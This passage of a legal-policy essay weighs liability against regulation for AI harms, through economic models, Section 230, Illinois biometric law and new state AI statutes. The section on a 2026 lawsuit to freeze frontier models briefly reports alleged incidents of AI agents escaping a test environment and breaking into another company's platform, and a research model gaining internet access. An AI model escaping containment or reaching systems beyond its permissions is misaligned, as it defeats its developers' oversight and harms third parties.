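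Shavell thought American law broadly followed these principles. It leaves most ordinary accidents to lawsuits and regulates the major hazards to health and the environment. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, illustrate the extremes with a homeowner cutting down a tree and a factory polluting the air. Requiring a permit for every tree would cost more than the occasional lawsuit over a crushed fence, but everyone who breathes the factory's smoke could not practically sue separately.

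### A worked example

Shavell models the first three questions in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h.

Each company knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across companies. It therefore has to set one standard for all of them, and does best to choose the care that would suit a company posing the average risk. Under liability, a company with assets of y, which victims will sue with probability q, minimizes

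x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

Suppose a company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x) of causing harm h, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The best level of care is then √h − 1. If half the companies would cause harm of 4 and the other half harm of 196, the first half should spend 1 on care and the second half 13. The average harm is 100, so a regulator who sets one standard for everyone would require spending of 9, which is too much for the safer companies and too little for the dangerous ones.

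The table shows the average cost per company, including both care and expected harm, when every company can pay in full.

| Chance that victims sue | Statute alone | Liability alone | Both together | Best statutory minimum if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.0 | 25.8 | 19.0 | 9 |
| 25% | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 19.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 1 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | None needed |

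Liability does better than a statute when victims sue more than a quarter of the time. Limited assets weaken liability much as a low chance of suit does. A dangerous company that is certain to be sued but has only $49 million takes the same care as one that could pay the full $196 million but is sued one time in four.

Using both lawsuits and a statute is at least as good as using either alone, and usually better. If suits are common enough to make the dangerous companies careful, the regulator can lower the minimum standard and stop wasting the safer companies' money. The drop from 9 to 1 is so large because the example has only two kinds of company. With a full range of companies, the best minimum lies between those two figures.

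Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't, such as how toxic a chemical is. If the companies underestimate the danger, they will take too little care even if they can pay damages and victims always sue. The regulator can correct this by raising the standard.

### Adding a statutory minimum to uncertain case law

Kolstad and colleagues also favor using both routes in some cases, but for a different reason. In their model, the company can pay damages and its victims always sue. As in Calfee and Craswell's model, however, the company doesn't know what standard a court will apply. A statute then sets a minimum level of care. Courts may demand more than the minimum, but the company assumes that they won't accept less. Because the statute rules out the most lenient decisions a court might have made, the company always takes more care than it would without the statute.

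Whether a statutory limit improves a company's choice depends on how much risk the company was taking before. In the worked example from Calfee and Craswell's model, the best level of risk was 5. A company that thought courts might set the limit anywhere from 1 to 9 chose 5.33, which was slightly too risky. Suppose a statute forbids any risk above 7.5, and the company thinks courts are equally likely to set the limit anywhere from 1 to 7.5. It will choose exactly 5. If the legislature had instead set the limit at 5, the level it wanted, the company would have chosen 4.26, which is too cautious.

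A company that expected courts to set the limit between 4 and 6 was already too cautious, at 4.38. A statutory limit of 5.5 would make it even more cautious, lowering its level to 4.10.

Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when courts also hold companies liable, a legislature should generally set the statutory minimum below the level of care it wants. A statute that critics call weak may therefore be about right if victims can still sue. But this result depends on how companies revise their expectations of the courts. A company might take less care if it reads the statutory minimum as a sign that courts will be satisfied with it. Their model also leaves out bankruptcy, administrative costs and mistakes in enforcing the statute.

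They suggest relying on a statute alone where a lawsuit would have almost no chance of succeeding. One of their examples is a harm so new that nobody understands its consequences, though people suspect they could be catastrophic.

### Which route a powerful company can subvert

Shavell's questions assume that judges and inspectors do their jobs honestly. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer drop that assumption in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), where they try to explain why the United States, which had relied mainly on private lawsuits, began to regulate so much of its economy between 1887 and 1917. They argue that industrialization produced companies rich enough to get the rulings they wanted from the courts, legally or illegally.

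The argument depends on how much money is at stake each time the law is applied. A safeguard might cost a company $1 million a year and prevent an accident that would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of happening each year and cause $300 million of harm. The safeguard is worth buying. But if the company can escape an adverse judgment by spending $50 million on influence, it will do so after an accident. Its expected cost without the safeguard is then only $500,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

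An inspector who checks for the safeguard every year needs to threaten a fine of only $2 million. Even if corrupting the inspector would cost just $5 million, a tenth of the cost of escaping the judgment, that is more than the fine, so the company buys the safeguard. Small, frequent penalties are harder to subvert than large, rare ones because the company gains less by escaping each one. If inspectors can be corrupted for even less, regulation fails too, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a country with very weak institutions may do best to attempt neither regulation nor litigation.

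For AI, lawful influence matters more than bribery, and it can affect both courts and statutes. A developer can outspend a bereaved family for years in court. It can also lobby legislators and agencies all year, which it can't do with jurors who haven't been chosen yet. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Glaeser and Shleifer's model therefore supports routine inspection under existing rules more strongly than it supports trusting a legislature to write good rules while the industry finances legislators' campaigns.

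### Three AI harms

The answers differ for a chatbot that contributes to a user's death, hiring software that discriminates, and a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

| Question | Chatbot death | Biased hiring software | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The vendor, though outsiders can test the software | The developer knows its model; governments may know more about weapons |
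| Could the company pay? | A large developer could; a startup often couldn't | Usually | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Often | Seldom | Perhaps nobody could |
| Which route costs less to run? | Courts, while deaths are few | Routine testing | A statute, given the size of the loss |
| Main route | Liability, with a modest statutory minimum | Required testing, with private suits behind it | A statute, with liability behind it |

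Families have shown that they will sue over deaths linked to chatbots. The developer holds the chat logs and test results and can change the model every week, so officials would struggle to write detailed rules that stayed sensible. Liability works well for this harm when the defendant can pay damages. It works badly when the defendant is a startup with a popular companion app and little money, which is the best reason to add a statutory minimum, such as a working check for messages about suicide. The minimum should be modest because, on Kolstad and colleagues' reasoning, developers may already be too cautious, though nobody knows whether they are.

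An applicant rejected by hiring software usually learns nothing beyond the rejection. Finding out whether the software discriminates requires comparing thousands of applicants, and few people will pay for that over one lost job. Some lawsuits still go forward. Derek Mobley, who said that employers using Workday's software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, and in May 2025 a federal judge let him seek out other rejected applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software, so even a very low rate of bias could affect many people who will never know.

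An inspector can find such bias much more easily than an applicant can. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan gave text-matching models résumés that differed in the name at the top. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the comparisons. Vendors have probably changed their models since then, but an inspector could easily repeat the test. A statute could require the test and publication of the results.

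Leaving enforcement entirely to an agency would be unwise, because a new president can change which cases it pursues. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects without proof of intent, which is the usual kind of case against software. If the statute includes a private right of action, people can still bring these cases themselves.

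**Catastrophe.** If an AI system helped someone cause $1 trillion of harm, a developer worth $200 billion could pay at most a fifth of it. In Shavell's model, the developer would take only as much care as if the harm were $200 billion. Insurance may not cover the rest. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims might also be unable to show which model the attacker used, and in the worst case no courts would remain to hear their claims.

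The answers to Shavell's second and third questions therefore strongly favor a statute, but the answer to the first doesn't, because no agency knows how to make a very capable model safe. A legislature can still require measures that don't depend on that knowledge, such as testing before release, protection against theft of the model, and prompt reporting of dangerous incidents.

### The argument over liability for AI

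The legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that courts are poor regulators of AI because they are inexpert, inconsistent and costly. The conflicting San Francisco rulings on training AI with books are good evidence of inconsistency. But legislatures are inconsistent too, and a developer facing fifty state statutes would have much the same complaint. Inconsistency is therefore an argument for national rules more than for statutes as such.

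Juries need less technical expertise than critics of litigation suggest. They decide whether a developer acted reasonably, not how to design a safeguard, and they do so after hearing experts from both sides and seeing the developer's own test results. Agencies have permanent staff, but many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. The cost of litigation should be compared with the cost of an agency that supervises every developer, including those that never hurt anyone. Mass litigation can be enormously expensive, but a few dozen suits a year would cost less than most agencies.

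The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, defend liability because it uses what developers know and doesn't require anyone to agree on rules in advance. Legislators can agree that a developer should pay for the harm it causes even if they disagree sharply about whether advanced AI could kill millions of people. If the developer is right that the risk is tiny, it should expect to pay little.

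That is the most attractive feature of liability, but a developer that honestly underestimates the danger will take too little care, and may discover its mistake only when an accident happens. The optimists in the industry would then be the least careful, and may also move fastest. Liability also leaves some disagreements to settle in advance, such as whether to apply negligence or strict liability and how much proof of causation to require.

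Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses the problem of limited assets by proposing strict liability for certain AI harms, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe. For example, a kind of carelessness might be 100 times as likely to cause a $10 million accident as a $100 billion disaster. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, it would escape $80 billion of the disaster's cost. Adding a hundredth of that, or $800 million, to the damages for each small accident would make the developer account for the whole risk before the disaster happened.

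The arithmetic is correct, but courts would struggle to apply it. A jury would have to estimate the odds of an event that has never occurred. Punitive damages traditionally require proof of malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In this example they would be 80 times. The scheme also works only if small accidents happen first and resemble the large one.

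Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, is less hopeful about what tort law can do alone and concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed. He and Weil disagree about the best tort rule, but neither treats present law as adequate for catastrophes. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, would instead let developers earn protection from tort suits by meeting approved standards.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, doubts that anyone has to choose between courts and a statute. Her model in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) is American drug law, under which an agency approves products and patients can still sue. Lawsuits reveal dangers the agency missed, and the agency can then improve its rules.

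The General Motors ignition switch case shows how a lawsuit can uncover a defect that regulators missed. Federal safety officials had twice considered investigating why airbags failed in some of the company's small cars, but decided against it both times. After Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths.

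The same case shows that this information is easily lost. The Meltons' first settlement, in 2013, was confidential, and the recall came months later. The parties in *Garcia* also settled on undisclosed terms. If legislators want lawsuits to inform regulators, they probably need either to stop settlements from hiding safety information or to require developers to report serious claims to an agency when families file them.

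Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, is suspicious of the demand for new rules and argues that the AI industry is seeking to escape laws that already apply to it. Her suspicion is partly justified, since "clear rules" can mean a federal statute that displaces state tort law and puts very little in its place. But a company can also want clarity for honest reasons, because the law that applies to chatbots is so vague. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether a proposal gives developers new duties or only removes old ones.

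### The suit to stop new models

All of these arguments concern what happens after someone gets hurt. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco judge to act before people get hurt. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

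The groups want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar each developer from building or releasing systems more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The second would bar each developer from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It lets private plaintiffs seek court orders and the return of money, but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

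- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups also claim that this conduct is a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The complaint relies heavily on the developers' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also describes a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly escaped a test environment and broke into another company's platform, days before OpenAI noticed.

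Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are skeptical of such suits. Defendants usually attack the plaintiffs' right to sue, because California voters decided in 2004 that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They have a fair chance on this point, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted the diversion of staff time as a sufficient loss for a doctors' association suing an insurer. The United States Supreme Court took a much narrower view of similar claims in 2024, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court.

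The groups must next show what law the developers are breaking. Their case against the fourth practice has a firm basis because hacking is already a crime, although they would still have to address whose intent counts. No statute forbids developing a very intelligent machine, so to stop that the groups would need nuisance law or the vague word "unfair". They would be asking a trial judge to ban the main activity of an industry that Congress has chosen not to ban. Californian courts can decline to issue orders under this law when doing so would mean settling complex economic policy or taking over an agency's work, and a judge who wanted to avoid the case could use that ground.

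Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they generally want strong evidence that the harm is coming soon. Amodei's estimate is a personal judgment about the future of AI as a whole, and it doesn't establish that any one company's next model will hurt anybody. The groups can fairly reply that a small chance of an enormous disaster may be worse than a near-certain minor one. Judges have little practice weighing such risks, and the developers would argue that stopping their work would also mean losing medical research.

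Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to write the order. A new model might be better than the old one at mathematics but worse at medical advice, and there is no agreed scale for deciding whether it is "more capable". The judge would have to choose the tests, decide what counts as an improvement and rule on each new version. The Eleventh Circuit refused to let the LabMD order draw a court into this kind of management. An order would also leave developers outside the case, including those in China, free to continue.

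In Shavell's terms, the groups are asking a court to do a regulator's job. Liability normally has the advantage of letting the developer, which knows the most, decide how to reduce the risk. A judge who bans a model in advance loses that advantage and has no technical staff to make up for it. A court could much more easily forbid something specific, for instance by ordering a developer not to test hacking agents on machines connected to the public internet. If the case survived an early motion to dismiss, the groups could also demand the developers' internal risk assessments in discovery.

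A state can avoid some of these problems. In his complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General invokes a power to enforce consumer law in the public interest, so Florida doesn't need to show that it lost money. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is narrower than a freeze, but the judge would still have to decide who would do the overseeing and what they should check. The motion was pending in mid-November.

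Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a pause from September 20 to October 1 and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access, so it is hard to say how much, if at all, the lawsuit contributed.

In an earlier attempt, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court in 2023 to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures, as he explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The suit had no visible effect, and ChatGPT remained available in Hawaii.

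As of November 13, none of the developers had answered the nonprofits' complaint and no judge had ruled on it. The White House had obtained a voluntary accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on September 29. The accord calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timetable or penalty. Swenson reports that Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, have stressed the need to regulate AI.

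ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes another suit, which claims that some of the same developers unlawfully agreed to slow AI development. A company may therefore be creating a nuisance if it races ahead, or breaking antitrust law if it arranges with its rivals to slow down. The San Francisco judge could order the defendants to stop but couldn't exempt a voluntary slowdown from federal antitrust law, whereas Congress could do either.

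## How to write a statute that settles the question, and why some do not

A statute about a technology can still leave the courts to decide what companies must do. How much it settles depends mostly on how precisely the drafters describe the required conduct, whom they allow to sue, how they calculate damages, and how they plan to keep the law up to date.

### The drafter's choices

Kaplow's case for writing a rule instead of a standard is stronger when the same situation recurs often. A legislature or agency pays to write a rule only once, but every company that faces the situation has to pay to interpret a standard.

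Suppose an agency would spend $4 million on tests and hearings to write a precise rule about chatbots and medical emergencies, but only $500,000 to write a duty of "reasonable care". Under the reasonable-care duty, each company spends $60,000 on advice about its chatbot, and one in fifty has a dispute that costs $300,000. Under the precise rule, the advice costs $10,000 and a dispute costs $50,000.

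| Chatbots the law covers | Total cost with a standard | Total cost with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 64 | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
| 500 | $33.5 million | $9.5 million |

The rule saves an average of $55,000 per chatbot, so it recovers its extra $3.5 million cost once it covers 64 chatbots. If the rule fit badly and made each company spend $20,000 on a precaution its chatbot didn't need, the saving would fall to $35,000 and the rule would have to cover 100 chatbots. If the technology also changed so fast that the agency had to start again every two years, the rule would have to cover 100 chatbots in each two-year period.

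Kaplow separates the choice of how detailed a law should be from the choice of when officials decide its content. A speed limit fits some roads badly because it is simple, and a legislature could write a longer rule with different limits for rain and darkness. That rule would take more work to write and to learn.

The next choice is who can sue. If individuals can, courts will interpret each undefined word fairly soon, at the expense of the first companies sued. If only an attorney general can sue, companies face fewer cases, but a vague word may stay vague for many years because no judge has to interpret it.

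If a statute sets a fixed sum for each violation, victims don't have to prove what a copied fingerprint or an unfair rejection is worth. The drafter then has to define how violations are counted, for example per person, per day or per message. The legislature can let an agency revise the details, order a regular review, or amend the statute after something goes wrong. An amendment should specify whether it applies to pending lawsuits.

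### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 after two courts in New York had disagreed about when online services were liable for defamatory material written by others. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a newsletter accused of defaming a rival publication. CompuServe carried the newsletter but neither wrote nor checked it. A federal judge compared CompuServe to a library or bookstore, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that it is distributing something defamatory, and ruled for the company without a trial.

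*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) began with an anonymous post on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board, which accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and removed offensive posts. A state judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. (Stratton Oakmont's founders later went to prison for fraud.)

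A service that read nothing was therefore fairly safe, while one that removed the worst posts risked liability for those it missed. In Congress, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden wrote a bill to remove this penalty for moderation, and it became law less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. Under its central sentence, which is 26 words long, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

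Section 230 is close to a pure rule. The main fact a judge needs is who provided the information, and the complaint usually shows that, so a company can often end a case before discovery. But Congress left one gap by not mentioning distributors such as bookstores, which can be liable once they know what they are selling. Cox and Wyden had been responding to the Prodigy ruling, which treated a service as a publisher.

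Kenneth Zeran tried to use this gap. In 1995 someone posted his phone number on America Online in advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Angry people called him every few minutes, and he complained to the company repeatedly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts. The judges reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, services would delete anything that anyone complained about.

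Most other courts followed *Zeran*, and later ones applied Section 230 to dating apps and to software that recommends posts. But courts also set limits. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a roommate-finding site for questions it made users answer about their sex and sexual orientation, because the site had helped create that content. The distinction between hosting content and helping create it is now central to the unsettled question of whether Section 230 covers AI output. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts had read the law too broadly.

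Supporters credit the law with making much of the American internet possible. Jeff Kosseff called his 2019 history of it *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that legal protection helped American companies outgrow their European and Asian rivals. In 2017 the consulting firm NERA estimated that weaker protection would eliminate 425,000 jobs in the United States and cost the economy $44 billion a year.

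The NERA figures deserve little weight. An internet trade group paid for the study, which also counted the protections in copyright law. Nobody can observe an American internet without Section 230, and the United States also had more venture capital than Europe and a huge market with one main language. But Section 230 probably did matter a great deal to sites such as Yelp, which publishes millions of complaints about businesses that can afford lawyers.

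Critics of Section 230 point to people whose suits against platforms it blocked. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and Herrick says they sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace expecting sex. He and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit. Three women who said traffickers had sold them as teenagers through advertisements on Backpage lost for the same reason in 2016. Congress responded in 2018 with an exception for sex trafficking, but it has made few other changes to the protection in thirty years. A clear statute can thus settle a question in a way that many people think is wrong, and the companies it protects will lobby to keep it.

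### The Illinois biometric privacy law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left them unsure who would get their fingerprints. The act's main duties are precise. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face or hand geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and obtain a written release.

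The section on lawsuits is much less precise. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue and may recover, "for each violation", either their actual loss or a fixed amount, whichever is larger. The fixed amount is $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The legislators did not explain who counts as aggrieved or how to count violations.

In 2014, a Six Flags amusement park scanned 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach's thumb for a season pass during a school trip and gave him no paperwork. His mother sued on his behalf but did not claim that anyone had misused the print. One Illinois appeals court held that a "technical violation" was not enough to sue, but another disagreed in a different case. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed, relying on a 1913 decision under which a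 person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal right.

The justices compared the law with two other Illinois statutes. The state's consumer fraud law requires "actual damage" before a person can sue, whereas its AIDS confidentiality law lets any "aggrieved" person sue. The legislators had already written both kinds of law, and one more sentence in 2008 would have prevented eleven years of uncertainty about which kind this one was.

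The dispute over counting violations involved far more money. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs. White Castle argued that she had sued too late because any claim arose at the first scan, more than ten years earlier. In February 2023 the state's supreme court held that a new claim arises with every scan. The vote was 4 to 3, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023).

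| Claim | One award per person | One award per scan |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who clocks in and out four times a day for a year, with a negligent employer | $1,000 | About $1 million |
| A truck driver whom a railroad scanned 1,500 times, if it acted intentionally | $5,000 | $7.5 million |
| White Castle's 9,500 current and former employees | $9.5 million to $47.5 million | More than $17 billion |

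The majority in *Cothron v. White Castle* asked the legislature to clarify how to calculate damages, and added that judges seemed to have discretion to award less than the full amount. Justice David Overstreet, dissenting from the refusal to rehear the case, replied that the court had given judges no criteria for using that discretion, so companies couldn't assess their "realistic potential exposure" (Washington Legal Foundation, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, 2023). He reported that filings under the law rose by 65 percent within two months of the ruling.

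Overstreet also imagined an employer with 100 workers that gets consent forms from 95 of them and is a week late with the other five. If each of those five scans a finger four times a day, the employer owes up to $100,000. In the terms of Calfee and Craswell's model, a small lapse triggers full liability, so a cautious employer has good reason to avoid fingerprint clocks.

Actual payments were much lower than the maximum. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a class of 45,600 truck drivers won $228 million from the BNSF railroad. The judge later set the award aside because damages were discretionary, and the railroad settled for $75 million. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 a worker before legal fees. But a company deciding whether to settle in 2023 could not have known that payments would be so far below the maximum.

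The legislature amended the law on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can get "at most, one recovery". The legislature did not specify whether the change applied to pending cases, so that became the next dispute. In November 2024 a federal judge in Chicago held that it did, as Inside Class Actions (2024) reported, but the court later reversed itself in the same case. At least two other federal trial courts and several state courts also refused to apply the amendment to older suits, according to JD Supra's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

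Whether the BIPA amendment covered pending cases depended on whether judges called it "substantive" or "procedural". *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity* (Bott, 2026) reports that one appeals judge remarked at the hearing that "billions of dollars of consequences" seemed to depend on the label. On April 1, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that the amendment covers pending cases, because Illinois courts treat a change in remedies as procedural and the legislators had changed the section on damages but not the duties.

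The judges also held that *Cothron* decided only when a claim arises, not how many awards a person can collect. If they are right, companies spent three years bargaining on the basis of a rule that no court had adopted. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final word on state law and could still disagree, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* points out.

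Even one award per person can total billions of dollars when a company has millions of users. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to hear an appeal, which let a class action proceed over Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the suit could be worth $32.5 billion, the equivalent of 6.5 million awards of $5,000. Apple admits that it never got written consent but argues that it doesn't hold biometric data.

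Eighteen years after Illinois passed its biometric privacy law, phone makers are still learning what it covers. On September 30 a federal judge refused to end most of a suit against Apple over "faceprints" in the iPhone Photos app. She rejected Apple's argument that it can't control encrypted data on its servers because it can't read that data (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). A trial will have to establish whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry, and whether Apple controls those that stay on users' phones. Samsung has won a similar suit because its users had not plausibly alleged that it had their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

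### Products that companies kept out of Illinois

Some companies have avoided the uncertainty by withholding products. Google disabled a feature that matched selfies with paintings in Illinois and Texas (Proskauer, 2018). Nest would not sell its doorbell's face-recognition feature in Illinois, according to Reason, and Trusted Reviews found that Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there. In May 2022 Meta turned off filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois, while insisting that the technology was not facial recognition under either state's law (Axios, *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois*, 2022).

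Vague wording explains only some of these decisions. Meta's decision is a good example of overcompliance, since the company gave up a product it believed was legal. But a doorbell company can hardly get a signed release from every visitor before scanning their faces, so even a clear version of the law would have kept the doorbell out. Legislators who want to protect visitors from face scans may consider that a success. The law professor Matthew Kugler told the *Chicago Tribune* that people might prefer having the selfie feature to keeping their privacy, but nobody has measured which they would choose.

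Private lawsuits can't be the whole explanation either, because only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law. That law dates from 2009, and Texas first sued under it in 2022, against Meta. The case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024 without a ruling on what the statute means. Texas companies faced far fewer suits than companies in Illinois, but they also learned much less about what their law requires.

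### American AI statutes

The main new AI statutes rely on government enforcement, as Texas did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets exact thresholds. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

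The danger that the framework must address is less clearly defined. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The thresholds for harm are specific, but a company can't easily tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident is material.

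SB 53 mostly lets a developer choose its own safeguards and set them out in a framework, so that they can change with the technology. The framework then becomes the rule, and it can be as vague as a statute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant something narrower. A state department must recommend each year whether to change the statute's main definitions, to keep the statute current.

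New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard much like negligence. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and made the act similar to California's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

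Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can readily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to judge whether those tests were good enough, because the profession has no accepted standard for adequate testing.

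Colorado's broader 2024 law required companies to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans and the like. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. The law gave individuals no right to sue, but many still feared that lawyers would exploit its ambiguities, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 because it couldn't agree on a revision.

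Then Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24, 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel. LawFuel also reports that a judge froze enforcement three days later. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

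The replacement for Colorado's AI Act drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties to inform consumers and maintain records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, which is hardly clearer than the original act's "substantial factor". If a recruiter glances at a software ranking and hires the person in fourth place, the two sides could dispute whether the ranking materially influenced the choice.

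The new law is clearer in other ways. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that rulemaking is now mandatory, so companies should get more detail. Under the old law, a software developer and the employer using its product could each have owed the full damages. Each now pays according to its share of the fault, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Courts have not yet settled how to divide liability this way for AI agents.

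Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will keep using governance frameworks to show reasonable care, even though the statute no longer requires them. The prediction seems sensible because a company could still face a negligence suit. But a company that built an assessment program for the February 2026 deadline prepared for duties that never took effect, and it may wait longer before preparing for the next statute.

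### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts systems by risk and lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list gives most companies a fair idea of whether they are covered. The duties are less definite, because the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, "sufficiently representative" training data, and "acceptable" remaining risks.

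European standards bodies were supposed to turn these words into technical instructions. The Commission, the EU's executive, asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. A company selling hiring software would have had to meet the duties in August 2026 without knowing how to measure accuracy or how much of it was enough.

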